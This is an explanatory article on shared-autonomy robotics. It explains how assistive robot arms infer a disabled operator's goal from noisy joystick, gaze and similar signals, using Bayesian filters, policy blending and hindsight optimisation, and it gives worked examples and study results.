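# Inferring a human operator's goals from noisy signals: Bayesian, learned and inverse-reinforcement-learning methods

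## The problem: many possible goals and few, noisy signals

In shared autonomy, a person (the operator) and a computer program (the assistant) both contribute to what a machine does. The usual example is an assistive robot arm on a wheelchair. The arm may have seven joints, while the joystick that steers it has two axes, left–right and forward–back. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people control a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm with one stick of a game controller. Two axes do not cover even the three directions in which a hand can travel, so the stick had two modes, one for moving the robot's hand across the table and one for moving it up and down. The goal is whatever the operator is trying to bring about, such as a grip on the blue cup.

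Operators with disabilities often have no better controls than this. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes mode switching as the current standard for people whose input devices typically have two or three axes. For *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), researchers interviewed and observed prospective users in their homes. Most could command only one or two independent directions of movement.

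Switching modes is slow and distracts from the task. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used such an arm every day. All three had trouble with the modes, and they often gave up on tasks like eating and left them to a caregiver. The researchers then timed six able-bodied people who used an arm to dial a phone number, pour water and unscrew a jar. Mode changes took 17.4% of the time. The sample was small, but the share hardly varied between people, and they had not become noticeably faster after more than a hundred switches each.

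An assistant that knew the goal could take over much of this work. Some systems ask the operator for it, for instance with a menu of the objects on the table. Herlant and colleagues grant that such systems are easy to operate, but people are often less satisfied when the machine makes the movements for them. The participants in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* wanted to stay in control at all times and distrusted fully autonomous robots. Operators also have to answer through the same narrow interface (speech, as Belsare and colleagues point out, is not an option for many disabled users), and they have to answer again whenever their goal changes. Inferring the goal from steering movements requires no extra input, because the operator makes those movements anyway.

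Changing the controls can help even without goal inference. Wang and colleagues remapped the joystick axes so that the robot's hand moves in the direction it points. With 11 non-disabled participants, average task time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds and mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4 per trial. Wang and colleagues object to goal inference because most methods need a list of possible goals, which is hard to get in a real kitchen.

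### The signals and what corrupts them

Joysticks and similar devices are the most common source of evidence. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 by how the operator gives input in *Shared Control/Autonomy*. They counted 54 with direct controls such as joysticks and keyboards, 44 with haptic devices (which push back on the hand), and 23 with physiological signals. Only two relied on implicit cues, meaning behaviour the operator does not intend as a command.

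Gaze is a useful signal because people usually look at an object before they reach for it, but they also look at obstacles, the gripper and people entering the room. Video can show the operator's movements or the scene. In Belsare and colleagues' system, a camera on the robot's wrist faces the table, and the system uses the image to identify the objects the operator might want and the joystick input as evidence of which one. For people who can barely move, electrodes can pick up the electrical activity of muscles (electromyography, EMG) or of the brain (electroencephalography, EEG). *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes these signals as noisy and low in bandwidth, with large differences between people and within the same person over time.

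Some of the noise arises between the person's decision and the device, as when a tremor adds unintended movement. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, therefore separate the physical action a person intends from the one the interface measures. They tested this on the sip-and-puff, a straw that responds to hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these four breaths move the robot and two change its mode, so a breath that is harder than intended can give a different command. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make this more likely. Ordinary joysticks can also produce unintended commands. On the arm that Herlant and colleagues tested, the operator selected gripper mode by pressing two buttons at once, and releasing one slightly late could select the wrong mode.

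Changes of mind are harder to classify. Herlant and colleagues noticed from participants' remarks that some decided mid-movement to grasp an object somewhere else. The person may have intended every input in such a movement, but an assistant that assumes one fixed goal would treat some of those inputs as noise.

### From inputs to a belief

To infer goals from inputs, the assistant needs a way to describe how someone acts toward a goal, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the hand and the objects. An *action* is something the operator can do in that state, such as pushing the stick left. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action (hence "Markov"). A *reward function* assigns a score to states or actions. Each goal has its own reward function.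 For "grasp the blue cup", it might be −1 for every second until the hand closes on the cup.

Rewards arrive step by step, but a good action may lead to reward only later. $Q(s,a,g)$ is therefore defined as the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for goal $g$. When the assistant has to choose its own actions without seeing the goal, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP.

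The assistant starts with a goal set, the list of goals it considers possible, and gives each a probability. These probabilities are its belief. Bayes' rule says how an input changes them:

$$P(g \mid \text{inputs so far}) \;\propto\; P(\text{latest input} \mid s, g)\; P(g \mid \text{earlier inputs})$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of this input if $g$ were the true goal. After multiplying, the assistant rescales the results so they add up to 1.

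The likelihood has to come from a theory of how people act. Perfect rationality will not do, since a single slip would then have probability zero under the true goal and would rule it out for good. The common choice is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \;=\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a,g))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a',g))}$$

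The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the modelled operator favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$, the operator pushes the stick at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the operator chooses the best action more and more often.

In this example, goal A is on the left, goal B is on the right, and the operator has three possible inputs. For A, "left" has a $Q$ of 1, "forward" 0.5 and "right" −1. For B, the values for "left" and "right" are swapped. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials for A are 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 4.73. Dividing each by that sum gives the first column below. The last column shows the belief in A after one such input, if both goals started at 0.5.

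| Input | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| forward | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| right | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

So one "left" raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88, and a "right" immediately afterwards returns it to 0.5. "Forward" is a sensible move for either goal and does not change the belief.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$, which somebody has to choose or estimate. At 0.25, one "left" raises the belief in A only to 0.62. At 3, it raises it to 0.998, so a twitch of the hand counts as near-proof. Repeated inputs can also make the belief too strong, because the calculation treats each one as fresh evidence. If the software reads the stick ten times a second, an operator who holds it left for one second makes the odds on A almost half a billion to one. If the operator then wants B,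 they have to hold the stick right for another full second just to return the odds to even.

A single $\beta$ also lumps bad choices together with slips of the hand. Gopinath and colleagues keep them apart by summing over what the person might have intended:

$$P(\text{measured} \mid a) \;=\; \sum_{\text{intended}} P(\text{measured} \mid \text{intended})\, P(\text{intended} \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the step in the task the person wants to carry out, such as moving the robot forward or changing its mode. They estimated both factors separately for each person, partly by showing a command such as "Soft Puff" on a screen and recording what came through the straw. In the two-goal example, suppose the interface confuses left and right one time in ten. A measured "left" then has probability 0.52 under A and 0.13 under B, and the belief in A rises to 0.80 instead of 0.88. In a study with ten people,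 corrections based on such inference significantly reduced task time and the number of mode switches.

### Predict, then blend

A belief does not move an arm. The most influential recipe for turning one into help is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out as a general description that covers many earlier forms of assistance. The assistant picks the most probable goal and computes the command $P$ that would serve it. It then mixes this command with the operator's own, $U$:

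$$\text{executed command} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

The blending weight $\alpha$ is the assistant's share of the combined command. If the operator commands 10 cm/s forward, the assistant commands 10 cm/s to the left, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the hand moves left at 6 cm/s and forward at 4 cm/s.

Computing $Q$ for every position of a seven-joint arm takes far too long for the prediction step. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compares whole paths instead. For each goal, it adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish from here, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The difference is the extra cost of the operator's detour if that were the goal, and the goal's probability falls exponentially with it. Suppose the best path to either of two objects costs 10 and the path so far has cost 4. If finishing would cost 7 for the first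 object and 9 for the second, the detours add 1 and 3. With equal starting probabilities, the first object has probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3})$, or 0.88. This is the noisily rational model applied to paths instead of single pushes, with $\beta$ absorbed into the units of cost.

Choosing $\alpha$ is a separate problem. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, had eight people steer the two-armed robot HERB by moving their own arms. Each trial had two objects to grasp, and in half the trials the experimenters made the robot predict the wrong one. A timid assistant raised $\alpha$ with its confidence but never took over completely. An aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

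Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds to tasks that lasted about 28 seconds on average. The aggressive assistant was 19.4 seconds slower overall, though the study was designed to include many wrong predictions. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, it was faster for every participant. The researchers estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That threshold comes from eight students and two objects, so it shouldn't be applied to other robots. The finding that the benefit depends on accurate prediction is more reliable. Small studies are common in this field, and the papers with user studies that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed had a median of ten participants. When the task was easy and the prediction correct, half the participants still preferred the timid version, some because they felt more in control.

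In this kind of blending, the assistant commits to a single goal, so it has no good candidate while two goals are equally probable. A rule that ties help to confidence then leaves the operator without help.

### Three families of methods

Systems that infer goals differ most usefully in what somebody has to supply before they work.

Bayesian filters and POMDPs need a set of possible goals and a likelihood, like the one above, that models the operator. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) consider it an advantage that every probability in these methods has a plain meaning, but a drawback that the answers depend heavily on the designer's modelling decisions and starting probabilities.

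Neural networks learn from data instead, either from recordings of behaviour labelled with the goal behind each one or by trial and error with a reward signal. Nobody has to specify how people steer, and the network can learn relations too complex for a hand-made formula. Hoffman and colleagues find that such models are more accurate than basic Bayesian ones, but that they are hard or impossible to interpret and need a lot of data. Good data about people are difficult to collect.

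Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs demonstrations. From examples of people acting, it works back to a reward function that would explain what they did.

The families of methods overlap. The path formula of Dragan and Srinivasa applies Bayes' rule to a set of goals, but its likelihood comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people minimise some cost, subject to noise. Many Bayesian systems also draw on maximum-entropy IRL. Hoffman and colleagues describe a hybrid that infers the goal by IRL and feeds it into a neural network, which predicts the movement. Reviewers also differ in how they classify the methods. Farhadi and colleagues, for example, put IRL under "model-based" methods, alongside models of cognition and biomechanics.

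### Novel goals and model mismatch

All three families can fail when the operator has a novel goal, one that is missing from the assistant's goal set or training data. Belsare and colleagues placed the target behind and between two other objects, and gave one assistant a goal set that contained only those two. The assistant rated each listed object by how close it was to the hand and how well the operator's push matched the direction to it. Since the target lay close to both, one of the wrong objects always got a high rating, and the arm veered from one to the other. One participant described the robot as "stuck in an infinite loop".

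People did significantly worse with this assistant than with no help at all. Their average frustration was 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 when they steered alone, and none of the 18 participants preferred the assistant. They could finish only because the designers had capped the blending weight at 0.8, which left the operator some control. The researchers had designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for this assistant, so the result is closer to a worst case than an average one. A second assistant, which used the wrist camera to find all three objects, did not have this problem.

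The other failure is model mismatch, in which the goal is on the list but the operator does not behave as the assistant assumes. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some people steer straight for the object and others move along one dimension at a time; some went over obstacles and some around them. An experiment by Herlant and colleagues incidentally shows how such a mismatch can arise. In a simple computer task, people could reach a target through a short diagonal tunnel that required many mode switches, or go around the obstacle. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when there was no delay on switching, but some went around when there was a delay of a second or two. An assistant that judges routes by distance would take the longer route as a sign of poor steering or a different goal, although it could well be faster.

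Operators also adapt to the assistant, which makes any fixed model of them go out of date but can help the assistant infer their goals. Four people who were shown the robot's predictions by Dragan and colleagues learned to exaggerate their movements toward the intended side, and a score for how clearly the movement revealed the goal (from −1 to 1) rose from 0.19 to 0.27. For four other people using a simulated robot built like a human arm, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.42. An exaggerated path is inefficient for the intended goal but even more inefficient for the other one, and the assistant updates its belief by comparing the two.

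The two failures, a novel goal and a mismatched likelihood, can be hard to tell apart from the joystick alone. In the two-goal example, a third object, C, could lie straight ahead but be missing from the goal set. If an operator who wants C pushes forward three times, the belief stays at 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. One small correction to the left then raises the belief in A to 0.88. If an operator wants A but first goes right to get around a vase, the belief in A drops to 0.12. The probabilities cover only the listed goals and always add up to 1, so they assign nothing to an unlisted goal or an unusual way of steering. The raw likelihoods give little warning either, because "forward" has a probability of 0.35 under both A and B, slightly more than the 0.33 it would have if the operator were pushing at random. A novel goal calls for a new entry in the goal set, while a mismatch calls for a different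 likelihood. An assistant that lowers $\beta$ whenever the inputs fit badly will treat a real new goal as clumsiness, and one that adds a goal each time will add goals that only reflect tremors.

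## A Bayesian filter that follows a joystick user's changing goal

The basic Bayesian calculation assumes one fixed goal, so an operator who changes their mind must first cancel out all their earlier pushes. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) compare such an assistant to an integrator, a component that adds up its inputs over time. While the operator holds the stick in one direction, the odds on the most likely goal grow without limit, and so does the effort needed to switch.

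In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) built a filter that allows for changes in the user's goal. A filter here is a procedure that keeps revising an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. They designed theirs for assistive robot arms with several objects in reach.

### One update of the belief

Each update starts by carrying the old belief forward. With probability $1-\Delta$ the operator still has the same goal, and with probability $\Delta$ they have switched to one of the others, all equally likely. For $n$ goals, the belief before any new evidence is

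$$\tilde b_t(g) \;=\; (1-\Delta)\, b_{t-1}(g) \;+\; \frac{\Delta}{n-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} b_{t-1}(g')$$

The filter then multiplies this by the likelihood of each new observation $\theta_i$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1:

$$b_t(g) \;\propto\; \tilde b_t(g) \prod_i P(\theta_i \mid g)$$

Jain and Argall set $\Delta$ to 0.1. Suppose the belief in A has reached 0.99 in the two-goal example, and the operator then pushes right, toward B. Carrying the belief forward gives 0.892 for A and 0.108 for B. Multiplying by the likelihoods of "right" (0.078 under A, 0.574 under B) gives 0.070 and 0.062. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a belief in B of about 0.47, compared with about 0.07 if $\Delta$ were 0. Most of the difference comes from carrying the belief forward, which raises the belief in B from 0.01 to 0.108 before the push is counted.

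Allowing for goal changes weakens the belief when the operator does not change goals. If they keep pushing left, the belief in A settles at about 0.98, or odds of 58 to one, so reaching 0.99 takes other evidence, such as a hand already close to A. The belief also fades when pushes favour neither goal. Ten "forward" pushes lower it from 0.99 to 0.55.

$\Delta$ is a probability per update, so its meaning depends on how often the filter runs. At ten updates a second, a $\Delta$ of 0.1 describes an operator who changes goal once a second on average. Operators don't change goals that often, so $\Delta$ is probably better read as the rate at which the filter discounts past evidence. Jain and Argall left the effect of different values to future work.

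Aronson and Short propose a different way to forget old evidence, by multiplying the logarithm of each goal's probability by a constant $k$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence. With $k = 0.9$, an operator who has pushed left for a long time must push right seven times before B becomes the likelier goal, compared with twice under Jain and Argall's rule. Aronson and Short derived their method mathematically and left user studies for later.

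### Distance and direction

One of the filter's two observations is the straight-line distance from the robot's hand to each object. Its likelihood falls exponentially with distance, so near objects gain. The other is the joystick command. For each object, a simple planner computes the command that would take the arm there, treating that object as an attractor and the others as repellers. The filter then measures the angle between this command and the operator's. This is the noisily rational model, with the angle standing in for $Q$:

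$$P(\text{command} \mid g) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta \,\cdot\, \text{angle to the path toward } g}$$

Jain and Argall fitted $\beta$ to recordings from a pilot experiment and got 0.045. They do not give the unit of the angle, but the value only makes sense in degrees. In degrees, a command that points straight at B and 45 degrees away from A favours B by 7.6 to one, about as much as one push in the two-goal example. In radians the ratio would be 1.04 to one, and the joystick would hardly affect the inferred goal. A moving average over two seconds smooths out small corrections and jitter.

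Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if the observations are independent given the goal. The filter can multiply in the likelihoods of any number of further signals if they meet the same condition.

### Help in proportion to the gap

The filter's confidence $C$ is the probability of the likeliest goal minus that of the runner-up. Below a gap of 0.3 the assistant does nothing. Above 0.9 its blending weight is 0.7, the maximum, and in between the weight rises in a straight line. The formula that Jain and Argall print for the middle stretch, $0.7\,C/0.6$, would reach 1.05 at the upper end, so they presumably meant $0.7\,(C-0.3)/0.6$. With that correction, the two-goal example continues as follows when the operator keeps pushing right:

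| Pushes to the right | Belief in B, Δ = 0.1 | Blending weight | Belief in B, Δ = 0 | Blending weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.70 toward A | 0.01 | 0.70 toward A |
| one | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.65 toward A |
| two | 0.87 | 0.52 toward B | 0.36 | 0 |
| three | 0.97 | 0.70 toward B | 0.80 | 0.36 toward B |

With the goal-change term, the assistant stops steering the arm after one contrary push of the joystick, whereas without it the assistant still steers strongly toward the object the operator has just given up. Jain and Argall stress that help toward the wrong goal can be worse than no help, and a filter that briefly becomes uncertain avoids some of that wrong help.

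### People and programs watch the same arm

To find out how hard the inference is, Jain and Argall first had people attempt it. An expert steered a six-joint Kinova MICO arm with a three-axis joystick in eight scenes of two to four objects. The expert kept to one goal in 22 recordings and switched partway through the other eight. Twelve able-bodied novices watched the arm replay all 30 movements and named the object it was heading for. They could revise their answer at any time or say "not sure".

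Four inference methods processed the same movements. The "amnesic" method uses only the current distance to each object. The "memory-based" method uses Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula, with distance travelled as the cost. The other two are versions of the new filter, one using distance alone and the other using distance and joystick commands. For all four, an answer counted only if its confidence exceeded 30%.

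People found the task difficult. They were right more often than wrong, but they were unsure much of the time and did worse when the goal changed. The two-signal filter was right for a larger share of the time than the people or any other method. Part of its lead over the people may come from their caution, since they tended to say "not sure" rather than risk a wrong guess. The amnesic method's output stayed uncertain until nearly the end of most movements, so it gave the fewest right answers and also the fewest wrong ones. The memory-based method's output was seldom uncertain, and it gave many right answers and many wrong ones.

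In the second study, the 12 novices steered the arm themselves. They fetched objects in three tasks and poured and placed things in a fourth. Each task had one extra trial in which they changed goal and pressed a button when they did. At first they steered without help while all four methods ran in the background. The amnesic method identified the correct goal for significantly less of the time than the others. Of the other three, the memory-based method did best when the goal stayed the same and the two-signal filter did best when it changed, but these differences were not significant.

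Log-loss separated the methods better. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability a method gives to the true goal. A perfect method scores 0, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving the true goal a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, while giving it 0.01 adds 4.6. After the goal changed, the memory-based method often gave a high probability to the old one. The two-signal filter had a significantly lower log-loss in trials where the goal changed.

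The path formula shows why. The distance already travelled is the same for every goal and cancels out, so the formula compares goals only by how much closer the hand has come to each since the start. Suppose A and B are each 50 cm from the start and 60 cm apart, and the operator covers 40 cm toward A before turning straight to B. The hand has to travel another 24 cm before it is as close to B as to A, and until then the formula favours A, even though the stick is pointing at B.

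A filter that uses only distance has the same weakness, although the goal-change term keeps it from becoming as confident. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) tested Jain and Argall's distance-only version on a mobile robot and proposed another filter, BOIR, which combines the length of the shortest path with the angle between the robot and the goal. BOIR averaged 94% accuracy and recognised goals much earlier than the distance-only version, which identified the right destination only when the robot was much closer to it. BOIR still made mistakes when several goals lay in line.

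With assistance, both versions of Jain and Argall's filter significantly reduced completion time and mode switches compared with steering alone. Participants were also significantly faster with the two-signal version than with the distance-only one. They switched modes less often with it too, but that difference was not significant. Everyone had steered without assistance first, so practice may account for some of the improvement over manual control. The study did not use the memory-based method to assist participants. The evidence that a goal-change term improves prediction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves assistance.

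### Evidence counted twice

Distance and joystick direction are not independent, even given the goal. An operator who wants A but goes right to avoid a vase pushes the joystick toward B, which also brings the hand closer to B. The filter treats this one detour as two pieces of evidence. If each signal alone would put B at 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.94. Trick and Rothkopf (2021) showed in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* that the more correlated two sources are, the less the second should reduce uncertainty, and at a correlation of 1 it should not reduce it at all. Their model learns the correlation from labelled examples, which an assistant would have to collect first.

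The two-second average causes a similar problem over time. One push affects every average for the next two seconds, and the filter multiplies each of them in as if it were new evidence, though forgetting limits the resulting error.

The assistant's own movements can also become evidence. If it wrongly settles on B and helps the arm toward B, the distance to B shrinks, which raises the belief in B further. *TASC* (2025), a system for tasks that involve two objects, such as putting one into another, avoids this by inferring the goal from how the operator steers the hand through space and assisting only with the hand's rotation. Operators therefore get no help with reaching. Jain and Argall's filter doesn't separate inference from assistance in this way, although its joystick signal comes only from the operator and can counteract the error.

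### Operators who are hard to read

The 2018 studies tested only able-bodied participants and used the same $\beta$ for all of them. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, extended the work to 24 uninjured people and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the three-axis joystick, and the other half used a sip-and-puff straw, which requires six control modes instead of three.

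Jain fitted a separate $\beta$ for each person on a training task. Log-loss rose significantly when he used other participants' values instead, so using a single value for all users reduces accuracy. The fitted values were higher for the joystick than for the straw, as one would expect if people can steer more precisely with the joystick.

Among the people with impairments, however, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick. Jain suggests that tremor and limited hand movement make its signal noisier, and that the straw's few commands may partly hide this noise. For these users, the memory-based method did worse with the joystick than it did for uninjured people, and adding joystick commands to distance did not improve log-loss while the goal stayed the same. With only three impaired people per device, these results justify further testing but little more. Both versions of the filter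 still significantly reduced completion time and mode switches in every group. The two-signal version was significantly faster than the other version only for uninjured people.

A personal $\beta$ measures how well someone steers overall, but not which mistakes they make. A person who regularly puffs too hard makes one specific error, but lowering $\beta$ reduces the weight the filter gives to all their commands. The error model of Gopinath and colleagues handles such cases better, but it requires a calibration session for each user.

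### Doing without a list of goals

Jain and Argall assume that operator and robot both know the full goal set, and the goal-change term only moves probability around within it.

In *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the list. Their system, GUIDER, infers what the operator of a wheeled robot with an arm wants to do by scoring places and objects, and the scores do not have to add up to 1. While the robot drives, GUIDER keeps a score for every cell of a map and raises the scores of places that lie ahead and contain something to interact with. At the destination, it finds objects with a camera and checks whether the gripper fits them. An object's score then grows as the gripper approaches and shrinks as it moves away.

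Five people each carried out five tasks in a simulator. In two of the tasks, the experimenters redirected the driver to another area on arrival. Contreras and colleagues ran the recordings through GUIDER and through BOIR, which received a list of all four areas. They measured stability, the share of the time after a method's first correct prediction for which its prediction remained correct. BOIR's median stability fell to 71.3% and 60.5% in the redirected tasks, even though it had the complete list of areas, while GUIDER's stayed at 100% in most of these trials.

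In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with recordings from a real arm in tasks like making tea and fetching medicine. In all 20 steps, the system's estimate fell within the correct set of candidate grasps, and it reached a confident prediction after 3.7 seconds, long before the first grasp. Because these tests replayed recordings, GUIDER did not assist anyone in them.

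It also only partly solves the problem of novel goals. The cameras now supply the list of possible goals, but every goal is still a place to drive to or an object to grasp. In the 2025 version, an object that starts with a score below 0.05 can never rise above 0.30. That rule prevents late false alarms, but if the camera software fails to detect the object the operator wants, steering toward it will never make it the confident prediction.

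### Gaze, motion and entropy

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze instead of distance. The system, developed at Amazon, helps an operator pick items out of a container with a seven-joint Franka arm. The operator watches a camera view on a monitor fitted with an eye tracker. The system discards the fast eye movements between fixations, during which people see little, and keeps periods of steady gaze that last at least a tenth of a second.

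A dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that repeats the same structure at every time step, combines gaze $Z$ with the direction of motion $M$. Like Jain and Argall, Genua and colleagues treat the two signals as independent given the goal. Their update has no goal-change term. Instead, it mixes the old belief with the updated one, using a smoothing factor $\lambda$ of 0.2:

$$b_t(g) \;\propto\; \lambda\, b_{t-1}(g) + (1-\lambda)\, b_{t-1}(g)\, P(M \mid g)\, P(Z \mid g)$$

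The old belief multiplies both terms, so smoothing weakens each piece of evidence but doesn't restore probability to a goal that has lost it. With this rule and the joystick likelihoods from the two-goal example, one push to the right would raise the belief in B from 0.01 to only 0.025. Genua and colleagues describe the system as responsive to changes of intent, but the operator never switched objects mid-reach in their trials. Gaze might compensate, because the eyes usually move to a new object before the hand does.

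The level of autonomy depends on the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out it is:

$$\hat H \;=\; -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_g b(g) \log b(g)$$

This is 1 when all $n$ goals are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. Gopinath and colleagues had used entropy as a switch, correcting a command only when entropy was below a threshold. Here it works as a dial. At each moment, the controller plans a short stretch of motion that minimises a weighted sum of two costs, subject to speed limits and a safe distance from obstacles. One cost, with weight $\hat H$, is the distance from where the operator is steering. The other, with weight $1-\hat H$, is the distance from the objects, each counted in proportion to its probability. Planning ahead and replanning in this way is called model predictive control. With the settings Genua and colleagues used, and nothing in the way, the target works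 out to

$$\hat H \times \text{operator's position} \;+\; (1-\hat H) \times \text{average object position, weighted by belief}$$

which is ordinary blending with $1-\hat H$ as the blending weight.

Entropy and the gap between the top two goals can give different results. Suppose two of six objects each have a probability of 0.5 and the other four are ruled out. The gap is 0, so Jain and Argall's assistant would not help. The normalised entropy is 0.39, so the newer system would take a share of 0.61 and steer toward the midpoint between the two objects. This helps while both lie in roughly the same direction, but close to them it leads to a spot with nothing to pick up.

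Twenty people tested the system on a container with six possible targets, picking three items in a set order. They also used two other predictive controllers. One pulls the arm toward all objects at once, according to distance. The other is given the target in advance but leaves the operator in full control until the hand is close.

| | Gaze and entropy | Known target, help only when close | Pull toward all objects |
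|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

All these differences were significant. On average, the belief in one object reached 90% after 2.6 seconds, which left time for the arm to do much of the reaching. The system beat a controller that was given the target, which is impressive, although that controller was slow mainly because it waited. The earlier help did not noticeably reduce participants' sense of control. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.65 with the new system and 5.80 with the one that waited, which is not a significant difference.

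The study had no condition with plain manual control, so it does not show how much time the system saves over steering alone. It also does not separate the contribution of gaze from that of motion, but Genua and colleagues plan to make that comparison. They also want to replace the entropy with the full belief, because the entropy of a tie is the same whether the tied objects are close together or far apart. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does this by passing a Bayesian module's full belief to a neural network, which learns how much to help.

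## A robot arm that helps before it knows the goal

When three bites of food lie close together on a plate, the first pushes of a joystick rarely show which one the operator wants. A robot arm could still do much of the work, because the fork has to turn downward and move to the plate whichever bite is chosen. Predict-then-blend assistants wait until one goal stands out, so they leave these movements to the operator. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed choosing the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals, weighted by their probability.

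Javdani and colleagues treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state consists of the arm's position $x$, which the assistant can observe, and the operator's goal $g$, which it must infer from the operator's inputs. At each step, the operator gives an input $u$, and the assistant uses a noisily rational model of the operator to update its belief $b$ about the goal, then chooses an action $a$. Each step has a cost that depends on the goal, and the assistant aims to minimize the expected total. Unlike Jain and Argall, Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal stays the same throughout the task. They also assume that operators steer as if they had no assistant.

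### Averaging the remaining cost

Let $V_g^\pi(x)$ be the expected remaining cost if the goal is $g$ and the assistant follows a plan $\pi$. A plan has to cover every sequence of inputs the operator might give. Since the assistant does not know the goal, it needs one plan that does well on average:

$$V^*(b) \;=\; \min_\pi \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^\pi(x)$$

For an arm that moves continuously, nobody can compute this minimum in practice. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP, which swaps the minimum and the average:

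$$V^{HS}(b) \;=\; \sum_g b(g)\, \min_\pi V_g^\pi(x) \;\le\; V^*(b)$$

Now each goal has its own best plan, as if the assistant were going to learn the goal right after its next move. The approximation can only underestimate the true cost, because separate plans are at least as good as a shared one. The problem has also become much easier, since finding the best plan for a known goal is an ordinary planning task. The assistant scores each possible action by

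$$Q(b,u,a) \;=\; \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a)$$

and takes the one with the lowest score. Here $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then doing whatever is best for goal $g$, so a low $Q$ is good.

Suppose "forward" costs 3 whether the goal is A or B, "left" costs 2 for A and 5 for B, and "right" costs 5 for A and 2 for B. The average costs are then:

| Belief in A | Left | Forward | Right | Best action |
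|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | forward |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | forward |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | left |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | left |

If the assistant assigns probability $p$ to goal A, "left" has an expected cost of $5 - 3p$, which falls below 3 once $p$ exceeds two thirds. At $p = 0.6$, an assistant that acted only on the more likely goal would go left, at an expected cost of 3.2. Jain and Argall's assistant would not help, because the probabilities of the two goals differ by only 0.2.

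*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) is one of the few works to compare this averaging rule with picking a goal at random, weighted by its probability, and following the best plan for it. In puzzles with doors, keys and gems, it found averaging safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable. In the one puzzle where the inferred goals were wrong, averaging failed, while the random choice sometimes helped by chance.

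Hindsight optimisation never makes the assistant act to gain information, because it assumes the goal will be known after the next action anyway. Suppose a fourth action, a small detour, has a cost of 3.2 for either goal and brings the hand to a spot where the operator's next push is certain to reveal the goal. When both goals are equally likely, the assistant still goes forward, because the calculated cost of doing so is only 3. But if the operator's next pushes are ambiguous and wrong turns add 0.5 on average, the actual cost of going forward is 3.5, and the detour would have been better.

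Javdani and colleagues think it is acceptable, even desirable, for an assistant in shared autonomy not to seek out information about the operator's goal. The assistant keeps getting information anyway, because the operator keeps steering. To seek it out, the assistant would have to push the arm to places where the operator's possible inputs differ most, and people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

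### From costs to movements

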